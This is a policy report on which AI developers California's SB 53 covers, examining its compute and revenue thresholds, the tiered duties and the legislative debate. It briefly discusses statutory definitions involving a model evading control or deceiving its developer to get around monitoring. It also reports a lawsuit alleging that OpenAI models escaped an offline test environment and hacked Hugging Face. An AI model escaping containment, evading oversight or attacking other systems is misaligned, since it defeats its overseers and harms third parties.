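# Which AI developers California's SB 53 covers: training initiation, affiliates and the $500 million revenue tier

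## The two coverage tests and the duties attached to each

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, is a law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first US state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

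SB 53 requires developers to publish documents, report serious incidents to the state and leave their employees free to raise concerns. It sets no safety standard that models must meet before release. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, AI changes so fast that early rules may turn out badly, but waiting may leave the public exposed, and the companies hold much of the technical knowledge. Lawmakers therefore let the companies design their own precautions, required them to disclose the evidence, and gave public bodies some means of checking it. New York and Illinois have since taken up similar frameworks.

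Which companies owe these duties depends on two tests, one based on the number of computing operations used to train a model and the other on the company's revenue.

### The compute test

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to many distinct tasks. The models behind general-purpose chatbots are familiar examples. A system trained on viewing habits only to recommend films is not a foundation model.

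Training such a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Each adjustment takes additions and multiplications, and training compute is the total number of these operations. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A processor performing a million billion operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such processors working together would take a little under four months.

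The figure is a total number of operations, not a rate, although official documents sometimes confuse the two. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative staff analysis for a hearing that September, describes the same number in an earlier bill as operations "per second".

Lawmakers defined frontier models by training compute because, according to the committee's analysis, AI has progressed mostly through scaling up training resources, so the leading models at any moment are generally the ones trained with the most computation. The analysis lists OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 among its examples of frontier models, using the term in its everyday sense. Under the law, only the amount of computation matters, so a model can be famous and capable without being a frontier model.

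The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added the definitions in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code. Subdivision (i) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The threshold is the same whichever of these number formats a developer uses, and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Subdivision (h) defines a frontier developer as a person, which includes a company, that has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, that much compute.

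Neither definition requires a developer to release its model. A company that trains a frontier model and keeps it in-house is still a frontier developer, though some of its duties begin only when it makes the model available to outsiders.

### The revenue test

Subdivision (j) defines a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that, "together with its affiliates", had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Under subdivision (a), an affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. The act has no term for a frontier developer with revenues at or below that threshold, so this report uses "smaller frontier developer".

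Revenue matters only if a company is already a frontier developer, because the act defines large frontier developers as a subset of frontier developers. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales that has trained its own model with far less than 10^26 operations has no duties under the act. A young laboratory that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations but has almost no revenue is a frontier developer and owes the lighter duties. If the chain bought control of the laboratory, the chain's sales would count towards the laboratory's total and move it into the heavier tier, though the date that change takes effect is a separate question.

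Summaries of the law often omit this two-tier structure. *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the law as applying to companies with annual revenues of at least $500 million. That is roughly right for the upper tier, but the act also covers developers with less revenue.

The compute line is a threshold on the model, while the revenue line is a threshold on the company. SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, had used two properties of the model: 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers amended SB 53 to add a $100 million revenue line to the existing compute line "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Later amendments raised the revenue line to $500 million and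 gave frontier developers below it a lighter transparency report. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a newspaper account written after the law took effect, gives the two lines as 10^26 operations and $500 million. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, with its first report due by 1 January 2027.

### What each group owes

Most of the duties turn on two further terms. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident has to be of a listed kind:

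- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

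A critical safety incident covers death or bodily injury that results from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. A model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring counts too, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, a model that breaks out of its test environment and hurts nobody would usually qualify only under the deception clause, if at all.

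| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report, on or before deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Seven items: website, a way for people to make contact, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, and other steps taken under the framework |
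| Frontier AI framework | No duty | Write, publish, implement and comply with it; review it at least yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery; tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No further duty |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | Make none about carrying out or complying with the framework |
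| Internal use of models | No duty | Send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Employees who raise concerns | No gagging and no retaliation; clear notice of their rights | An anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported |

None of the seven items in the report concerns danger, and a company that publishes an ordinary product page would already have most of the information. A developer may include the report in a system card or model card, the technical summaries that many laboratories already issue. A developer that never deploys the model does not need to produce a report. Under the act, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is for the third party to help develop or evaluate it.

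A large frontier developer's most important duty is to publish a framework, a set of protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company would treat a model's capabilities as dangerous, the mitigations it would then apply, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model in internal use evades oversight. The company decides the content, since according to the committee's analysis the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. But the developer must then follow its framework, so any voluntary promise in it becomes a legal duty.

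Both groups may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The ban on misleading statements does not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Lawyers' summaries of the tiers are not always reliable. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) says all frontier developers must have an internal reporting channel, but the statute requires one only of large frontier developers. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) presents the 24-hour deadline as part of reporting to the Office of Emergency Services, but under the statute the urgent report goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the incident, such as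 the police. The start of the 15-day deadline is also unclear, because it runs from the day a developer discovers the incident and the act does not define discovery. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers, advises them to settle on a definition themselves. When that guide was written, the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and offered only contact details.

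### Who can enforce the duties

Section 22757.15 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies when a developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover it. The last rounds of amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million.

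The civil penalty clause begins with the words "A large frontier developer that fails" and applies only to large frontier developers. Three of the four failures it lists concern duties that smaller frontier developers also have. A smaller developer that doesn't report a fatal incident therefore breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under the act. The same is true of a smaller developer that chooses to meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule and then fails to comply with it. The act expressly makes that failure a violation, but only a large developer can face a civil penalty for it.

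Morrison Foerster's note *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) reproduces the limit correctly. It is easy to miss elsewhere, since the official digest at the head of the bill refers to a civil penalty for noncompliance without mentioning the developer's size. The Legislature may well have spared smaller developers the penalty deliberately, since its findings include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". That aim fits less well with a smaller company that has crossed the compute threshold, because such a company is hardly behind the frontier as the act uses the term.

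Employees have a stronger remedy, which applies to frontier developers of any size. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code forbids a frontier developer from silencing or punishing a covered employee who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the protected activity probably contributed to the employer's action, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can order interim relief that stays in force during an appeal, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins.

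Unlike the rest of the act, this part defines catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models generally, so an employee of a frontier developer can report a danger from a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

However, a covered employee must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and late amendments removed contractors. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that these changes weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had sought. Other employees keep the general protection of section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which already covers reports of lawbreaking to public bodies. All of these remedies address only how the person who reports is treated. An engineer at a smaller developer who tells the Attorney General that the company never published its transparency report is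 protected from retaliation, but winning a retaliation case would not make the company publish the report.

Smaller developers might still be sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which starts at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code and prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It has no revenue threshold. California courts have long let plaintiffs use it against conduct that another statute makes unlawful, so failing to publish a transparency report could in principle qualify. SB 53 leaves some room for such a suit. Section 5(c) provides that the act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and the act reserves only the civil penalty in section 22757.15 to the Attorney General. However, the Legislature chose to penalise only large developers, and a judge might see a suit under the older law as an attempt to avoid that limit.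 A private plaintiff would also need to have lost money or property, and it is hard to see how a missing disclosure, such as the list of languages a model supports, would cause that loss.

Applying California's Unfair Competition Law to a smaller developer's breach of SB 53 is an interpretation, and no known ruling supports it. The lawyer who comes closest to making this argument is Lily Li, founder of Metaverse Law, who told IAPP that consumers could use companies' disclosures as evidence of unfair and deceptive trade practices under state or federal law. Her remark concerns what companies publish, so it is little help against a developer that publishes nothing. She also didn't mention smaller developers or name the Unfair Competition Law.

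The Attorney General has at least been willing to use the older law against an AI developer. On 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over an incident in July. OpenAI models got out of an offline test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites section 17200 and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision, but not section 22757.15. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and wants a court to change the company's practices and take any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears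 to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

These are allegations, and OpenAI is a large company, so the case may never address the position of a smaller one. But a claim based on deceptive safety promises doesn't depend on SB 53's penalty clause or the developer's revenue. A smaller frontier developer that misleads the public about catastrophic risk is probably more exposed to such a suit than one that only fails to file.

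## The case for placing heavier duties on companies with large revenues

Supporters of SB 53 argued that companies with large revenues should have heavier duties because they can afford to comply and because small companies are less likely to build dangerous models. People often combine these reasons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did so in its letter supporting the bill, which praised the exemptions for smaller companies because such companies are "less likely to develop powerful models" and should not carry unnecessary burdens. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces the letter.

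The two reasons for tying heavier duties to revenue lead to different conclusions when a small company builds a dangerous model. Its limited ability to pay is still a reason to spare it the heavier duties, but the argument that small companies are unlikely to build dangerous models no longer applies.

### Large companies can bear the cost

Much of the work SB 53 requires of large frontier developers, such as writing a framework and assessing models against it, costs about the same whatever the company's revenue. A hypothetical cost of $5 million a year would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 25 per cent for a company with revenue of $20 million.

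At the committee hearing of 11 September 2025, Senator Wiener said "We don't want to place the same obligations on startups" as on a Google, a Meta or an OpenAI, and added that some would say startups lack the same resources (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). The committee's September analysis gives the same rationale, describing the upper tier as the "better-resourced" developers.

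The extra cost may be small for the largest companies, because many of them were already doing the work. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener, noted that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily committed to safety testing and written protocols. The bill would turn those commitments into law. Anthropic's letter cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it evaluates models and reduces their risks, and mentioned similar approaches at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, and a coalition of advocacy groups wrote that the requirements were minimal compared with what large companies already did, in a letter printed in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) report on the final bill.

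The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association that opposed the bill, argued in the same Senate report that detailed safety protocols would take startups' resources away from innovation. That argument also supports the tiers, because it is as good a reason to excuse startups from the protocols as it is to reject the bill.

Anthropic also argued that as models grow more powerful, laboratories could be tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals, and that a shared legal duty would reduce that temptation. This is a good reason to bind all the leading companies, but a weaker reason for a revenue threshold, because smaller frontier developers with no framework to follow also compete with them.

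The main weakness of the argument from cost is that a company with little revenue can still hold a great deal of investors' money. In his statement in the committee's July analysis, Wiener described companies above the compute threshold as "spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on training. A company that can raise that much can probably pay for a safety team. The argument is more convincing for a startup that gets cheap computing power, for example from a cloud partner, or for one that crosses the threshold years from now, when training costs less.

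### Small companies are less likely to build dangerous models

Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked whether people with bad intentions would obey the law. Wiener answered that the most robust parts of the bill applied to companies with revenue of $500 million or more, which he said "are the companies that are typically deploying these massive models". Training a model with 10^26 operations is very expensive, so only a limited number of laboratories do it.

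Wiener's observation is plausible for companies in general, though whether it holds for the actual frontier developers is a separate question of evidence. It explains why the law has a compute threshold, but does much less to explain why the law also needs a revenue threshold. The revenue test applies only to companies that have already trained a very large model or started to, so it doesn't matter that most companies their size never will.

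One way to repair the argument is to treat revenue as a rough sign of reach. A company with large sales usually has many users, so more people have the chance to misuse its models. Wiener may have had something like this in mind when he spoke of deploying models as well as training them. But he also noted that some laboratories release their models openly, and an open release can reach many people while bringing in almost no revenue.

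A better argument for the revenue tier is that the compute threshold stays fixed while the largest training runs keep growing. The committee's September analysis cites a projection that some models would use about 100 times as much computation by 2026 as in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. That implies a hundredfold increase between 2026 and 2030. If the projection holds, a model trained with just over 10^26 operations will be far behind the leading models by the end of the decade, and ordinary startups may be training such models.

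Finding (k), one of the declarations at the start of the act, can be read as supporting the revenue line because it aims to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. On this reading, the line has little effect in the early years, when almost any company above the compute threshold is near the frontier, but it keeps the heavier tier small later on. However, if the compute threshold falls out of date, the Legislature could raise it instead of relying on a revenue line.

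### How the revenue line entered the bill

SB 53 began in February 2025 as largely a whistleblower protection bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). Wiener added the transparency duties in July. In his press release, he promised that they would apply only to "a small number of well-resourced companies", but the bill then defined a "large developer" by the compute threshold alone, with no revenue test. Wiener seems to have considered the compute threshold a sufficient test of resources.

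The definition then changed three times in two months.

| Version in 2025 | Who had the heavier duties | Developers above the compute threshold with less revenue | Who could change the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Every developer above the compute threshold | No separate treatment | The Attorney General, by regulation |
| After the July committee amendments | Those with revenues above $100 million | No transparency documents to publish | The Attorney General, by regulation |
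| 2 September | Those with revenues above $500 million | No transparency documents to publish | The Attorney General, by regulation |
| 5 September | Those with revenues above $500 million | A short transparency report, and incident reports | The Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

The July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains the first revenue threshold by citing a report from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a panel of experts that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The panel considered training compute an imperfect way to decide whom to regulate, and thought it might work best as an easy first filter to find developers who may deserve closer scrutiny. According to the analysis, Wiener responded to these concerns by agreeing to add a threshold of $100 million, a figure from a proposal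 that Anthropic had published earlier that month.

A revenue test doesn't quite address the panel's doubt about whether compute picks out the right developers. It removes some developers from the list, but it doesn't show that those left deserve more scrutiny than those removed. The analysis's other reason for the test, sparing startups an undue burden, supports it much better, and is an argument about ability to pay.

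The increase to $500 million came shortly before the amendments of 5 September, although the committee's later summary lists them together. It already appears in the California Legislature's (2025) floor analysis of the 2 September text, which justifies the figure as a way to avoid over-burdening "smaller startups", the same phrase the committee's staff had used to justify $100 million. That phrase poorly describes a company with revenues of $400 million. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported both the increase and the removal of independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

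Several people described where the late changes came from, none of them in much detail:

- The committee's September analysis attributes them to a wish "to address opposition concerns".
- Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told the hearing that the final round came from negotiations with the Governor's administration and stakeholders, partly to meet good-faith concerns about large developers.
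- Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, gave the San Francisco Public Press a longer list: the Governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics.
- Wiener himself told the newspaper on 17 September that he could not recall many of the details.

Winshell's (2025) summary of the newspaper's article, in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, is blunter and links the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying. None of these accounts identifies who proposed the $500 million threshold. In the letter that the committee reproduced, the main trade associations did not ask for it and objected to using a developer's size at all.

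The amendments of 5 September partly broadened the law. Under the July committee's version, a company that trained an enormous model and earned $90 million would not have had to publish a transparency report. The two-tier system brought such companies back into the law, with lighter duties. Wiener said at the hearing that smaller entities would "all have some level of obligation". The amendments also narrowed the law by removing foundation models below the compute threshold, which large developers' protocols had until then covered unless the developer excluded them.

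The last change replaced the Attorney General's power to rewrite the definition with an advisory role for the Department of Technology. The July text let the Attorney General rewrite it by regulation from 2027, but only to cover "well-resourced large developers at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The final act keeps the reference to resources in section 22757.14(a)(3), under which the department considers how to update the definition of a large frontier developer so that it covers "well-resourced" ones.

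That provision is the clearest evidence of what the Legislature meant the upper tier to do. It describes the companies by their resources and doesn't mention how dangerous their models are, so of the supporters' two arguments, the statute relies on ability to pay. If the department found a frontier developer with low revenue and several billion dollars from investors, the provision would clearly allow it to recommend a better measure of resources. The provision less clearly covers a poorly funded developer with an unusually dangerous model. The committee's September analysis says the department may recommend criteria based on model capabilities, so the wording probably doesn't prevent such a recommendation, although it doesn't call for one.

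The committee approved the amended bill by 12 votes to 1. The Assembly passed it 45 to 7 the next day, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### Leaving smaller companies to a later law

In finding (n), the Legislature accepted that foundation models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. The argument from likelihood is therefore only a claim about the present. The argument from cost is unaffected, because it doesn't assume that small companies are harmless.

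A year earlier, in his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones that bill targeted, or more so. His administration then took part in the negotiations over SB 53, which places its heaviest duties on fewer companies than a compute threshold alone would reach. The two positions are not strictly inconsistent, since Newsom also objected to the strictness of SB 1047, and SB 53 demands far less. But a revenue threshold does nothing to address his concern about smaller models.

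Dixon raised the same worry at the hearing. She said dangerous actors "may be under 500 million" and so escape notice. Wiener replied that lawmakers are always striking a balance, that smaller companies would still have simplified duties, and that no law stops everyone who is determined to ignore it. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, added that the whistleblower protections would let well-meaning employees report dangers their employers kept quiet. Both answers are fair, but neither addresses the more likely case of a small company that obeys the law and means no harm but has never assessed its model for catastrophic risk.

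The bill's sponsors wrote that if other developers needed to be covered, the Attorney General would report to the Legislature and ask for legislation. The July text required the Attorney General to send the Legislature a proposal promptly on finding that less well-resourced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. But amendments had already replaced that arrangement by the time Senate staff printed the sponsors' letter on 12 September. The committee's account of the Department of Technology's new role describes a yearly review of the definitions but includes no comparable duty to act promptly on such a finding.

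There is still a decent case for proceeding in stages. SB 53 mainly gathers information, so it makes sense to start with the companies that can supply the most with the least burden. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, so the state should hear about some problems at smaller ones. But the September amendments narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, so the first official sign of trouble at a smaller developer may well be an injury. A large developer's framework and risk summaries can give the state some warning before anyone is hurt.

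New legislation is also slow. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and its successor, SB 53, took effect fifteen months later, even though it had the same author and much of the thinking was already done. A similar delay may be acceptable if small companies become dangerous gradually and the Department of Technology notices, but a new law would come too late if a small company had already released a dangerous model's weights for anyone to download.

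## The case for judging the model and not the company's size

Three business associations asked that SB 53 "focus on model risk, not developer size". The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet made the request in a joint letter opposing the 5 September 2025 text unless lawmakers amended it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed the letter in its September analysis.

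They wrote that a small company can build a model with capabilities similar to a large developer's, so a law aimed at large developers does not cover some dangerous models. They also objected that the bill puts "significant costs" on models that perform well and are responsibly built. In support, they quoted *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the expert panel that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047.

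### Four kinds of threshold

The panel defined a threshold as a simple rule that compares a measured quantity with a fixed value and applies closer scrutiny to anyone who exceeds that value. It called all thresholds imperfect because most risks rise gradually while a threshold divides companies sharply, and because lawmakers can use only what they can measure. It sorted possible thresholds for AI developers into four types and matched each with a rule from another field.

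| Type | Example for AI | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-level | Number of employees | Partial exemption from keeping workplace injury logs for businesses with at most 10 employees |
| Cost-level | Cost of the computation used to develop a model | Clean-air permits for facilities that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year |
| Model-level | Results on tests of finding software vulnerabilities | Limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products |
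| Impact-level | Number of commercial users | Extra EU rules for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users |

Revenue measures the developer. The panel counted training compute as a cost, although SB 53 uses it to define a kind of model. Compute measures what a developer put into a model, but it takes a capability test to measure what the model can do, so a law based on compute could ignore the company's size and still fail to measure the model's risk.

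The panel first advised lawmakers to choose the type of threshold that fits the purpose of the law. If they want to discourage the misuse of dangerous capabilities, they might classify developers by how their models perform in tests. If they want to encourage startups, an exemption based on headcount or revenue may be appropriate. Under US labour law, for example, businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue can already be exempt from some federal record-keeping duties.

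Its second piece of advice was that lawmakers should ask when a company can know that the law covers it, how hard the threshold quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check the answer. The act gives the Department of Technology similar points to consider in its yearly review. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists. The previous year's revenue meets these criteria fairly well, since companies already calculate it and accountants have settled methods for doing so.

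### Two errors that company-wide measures can make

The panel nevertheless concluded that generic developer-level thresholds "seem to be generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". It gave two reasons:

- They can miss important developers, because many small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models. The panel's example, which the associations repeated, was the Chinese company DeepSeek.
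- They can catch large, established companies in other industries that are only exploring AI, because a figure for the whole company doesn't separate its AI work from everything else it does.

The associations quoted most of this passage but left out one sentence, where the panel observed that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may be relatively small by measures such as headcount. Leaving it out weakens their case only a little, because a company with few employees can still have very large sales, which makes the sentence a better argument against counting staff than against counting revenue.

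A more important omission is the panel's advice about startups, a few pages earlier. The panel thought a revenue threshold might be suitable for sparing smaller companies, which the Legislature also wanted to do. The associations could reply that SB 53 is a safety law and that its threshold should follow that main purpose. But the act has both purposes, and the panel's advice doesn't settle which should prevail when they conflict.

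The panel also limited its warning to "customary" measures that take no account of the AI industry. SB 53's revenue test is such a measure, since it counts gross revenue from any source. The warning applies less to a company-level measure designed around AI, such as a developer's spending on AI research. The panel published its report in June 2025, before SB 53 had a revenue test, so it was not judging the combination of tests that the Legislature later adopted.

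### How the enacted law handles each error

SB 53 largely avoids the second error. The definitions in the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), apply the revenue test only to companies that are already frontier developers, so a bank that just buys access to another company's chatbot has no duties under the law.

A small part of the problem remains. A carmaker that trained one model above 10^26 operations for its own factories would fall into the heavier tier because of its car sales, even if AI contributed almost nothing to its income. But a company that has paid for a training run that large is doing more than exploring AI.

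The first error remains, though the associations overstated it. They said the bill covered models above the compute threshold "but only if" the developer had at least $500 million in annual revenues. That is wrong for the version they were discussing, which imposed lighter duties on smaller frontier developers. Their description fits the 2 September text better.

Correcting the mistake narrows the objection, but it is still serious. If a smaller frontier developer's model is as dangerous as a large company's, the public will learn much less about it because the smaller developer has lighter duties.

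A company must pass both of SB 53's tests to enter the heavier tier, so adding a model test to the revenue test can only remove companies. That prevents the error of including a retailer that has no powerful model, but not the error of leaving out a small company that has one.

The European Union's AI Act places models trained with more than 10^25 operations in its stricter category by default, but the regulator may also consider other evidence, such as capability tests and the number of users. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to a risky model that the numerical thresholds miss. The California panel cited this arrangement when it agreed with other researchers that no single measure is adequate.

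### What a rule based only on the model would do

The simplest way to meet the associations' request would be to delete the revenue test and keep the compute threshold. Every company above 10^26 operations would then have the same duties as the largest companies, as it would have under the bill's text of 8 July. A laboratory with $20 million in annual revenue would have to write and follow a framework or face the civil penalty. A single maximum penalty of $1 million would equal 5 per cent of that revenue, compared with 0.2 per cent for a company with $500 million in revenue.

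That change would do nothing about a dangerous model trained with less computation. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from a think tank that broadly approves of the act, warns that this gap will grow because the efficiency of training methods often doubles every 16 months. At that pace, a developer could match the capabilities of today's 10^26 model in four years with about an eighth of the computation, well below the threshold, while older, less efficient models would still be above it.

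The other possibility is to test what models can do and apply the heavier duties to the dangerous ones. The table compares these approaches for four hypothetical companies, each with a single model.

| Company and model | SB 53 | Compute threshold alone | Capability threshold alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small laboratory, dangerous model above 10^26 | Lighter duties | All duties | All duties |
| Small laboratory, harmless model above 10^26 | Lighter duties | All duties | No duties |
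| Small laboratory, dangerous model below 10^26 | No duties | No duties | All duties |
| Large company, harmless model above 10^26 | All duties | All duties | No duties |

The capability threshold gives the best results in the table, but only because the dangerous models are assumed to be known already. In practice someone would have to test the models first, and risk assessment is one of the main burdens that smaller developers avoid under SB 53. If the state left the testing to the companies, each would in effect decide for itself whether the law covered it. The panel warned about this, citing widespread non-compliance with an earlier New York AI law that left the decision to companies. It considered capability tests promising, but said it was still an open question which tests people could trust.

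In its heavier tier, SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover capability thresholds, so a model's risk already affects what a large company has to do. The risk has no effect on a smaller developer's duties, which is the strongest version of the associations' complaint.

Practical difficulties of this kind lead some people who dislike developer-level thresholds to prefer compute for now. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), its comments on the panel's draft, the Institute for Law & AI agreed that compute thresholds, combined with other measures, were preferable to developer-level ones at present. It argued that a threshold should be clear, measurable, verifiable and related to the risk in question, and that compute, though imperfect, met those criteria best. This is a good reason to use compute to decide which developers the law covers, but it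 is less helpful for deciding whether they should all owe the same duties, because compute doesn't show what a company can afford.

### Wider coverage or a narrower law

The associations asked for both, in different respects. In September they objected to "the exclusion of other developers" whose models pose catastrophic risks, and ended by asking for "a risk-based framework for all frontier models". This wording suggests they wanted the law to cover more companies.

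But in their July letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also printed, they urged a closer focus on risk "so as to not capture all big foundational models". They also objected that the bill left developers to justify excluding a model from their safety protocols.

The July letter already had almost the same heading about model risk and developer size, although the bill then had no revenue test. The associations were objecting to the compute threshold, which they treated as a measure of the developer's resources because the bill's findings said it captured only companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars. They called compute a flawed proxy for catastrophic risk that ignored capabilities and might soon become obsolete. They also cautioned against relying on training cost, as SB 1047 had done. A year earlier, a coalition letter against SB 1047 from CCIA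 (2024) had said the bill would "fixate on computing power and cost rather than capability".

Deleting the revenue test alone would therefore not have satisfied their July position. They wanted the law to apply based on a model's capability, but neither of the letters on SB 53 specified a test for it. The closest they came was to suggest in July that the bill could anticipate national or international benchmarks for evaluating what models can do.

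The associations also wanted lighter duties for the companies the law did cover. In their September letter, they asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, enforcement focused on material failures, and limits on a developer's responsibility for models that others had modified. They called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error "excessive". If lawmakers had dropped the revenue test and changed nothing else, smaller frontier developers could have faced the same fine.

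Before Wiener added the transparency duties to SB 53, CalChamber said in *2025 Business Issues Privacy and Cybersecurity Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it would support reasonable safety frameworks "that do not regulate the AI systems or models themselves". It preferred the narrower approach of requiring certain best practices, prohibiting some applications and punishing bad actors. A law could use a model's risk to decide which companies it covers and still fit this approach, provided it regulates only what those companies do. Rules on how developers build dangerous models are harder to reconcile with it.

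Other industry groups wanted the law to consider how people use a model. In July, the Chamber of Progress asked for a threshold based on a model's capabilities, operating setting and specific uses. It was objecting to a $100 million compute-cost threshold that was in SB 1047 but not in the 8 July text of SB 53. BSA, a software industry association, argued that broad regulation of the largest foundation models ignores the difference between high-risk and low-risk uses. It also said that business customers often have security teams and policies that individual users lack. This argument is stronger for ordinary misuse by customers than for theft of a model's weights or loss of control inside the laboratory, which can happen before any customer uses the model.

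## The case for measuring a company by its spending on AI

The business associations objected to measuring the developer at all. Others accept measuring the developer but think the law should count its spending on AI, either instead of its revenue or alongside it. Research spending shows how much effort is going into new products, which revenue from existing ones can miss. A laboratory with generous investors can spend heavily for years before it sells anything.

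Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in detail for developer-level thresholds based on spending in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. The paper came out on 7 July 2025, before SB 53 had a revenue test. It compares regulating companies with regulating models or their uses but doesn't discuss revenue as a trigger, so it supports developer-level thresholds more directly than it counts against California's revenue test. Dean Ball joined the White House science office after writing it and now works at OpenAI, according to Ziosi.

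### Why the duties should attach to the company

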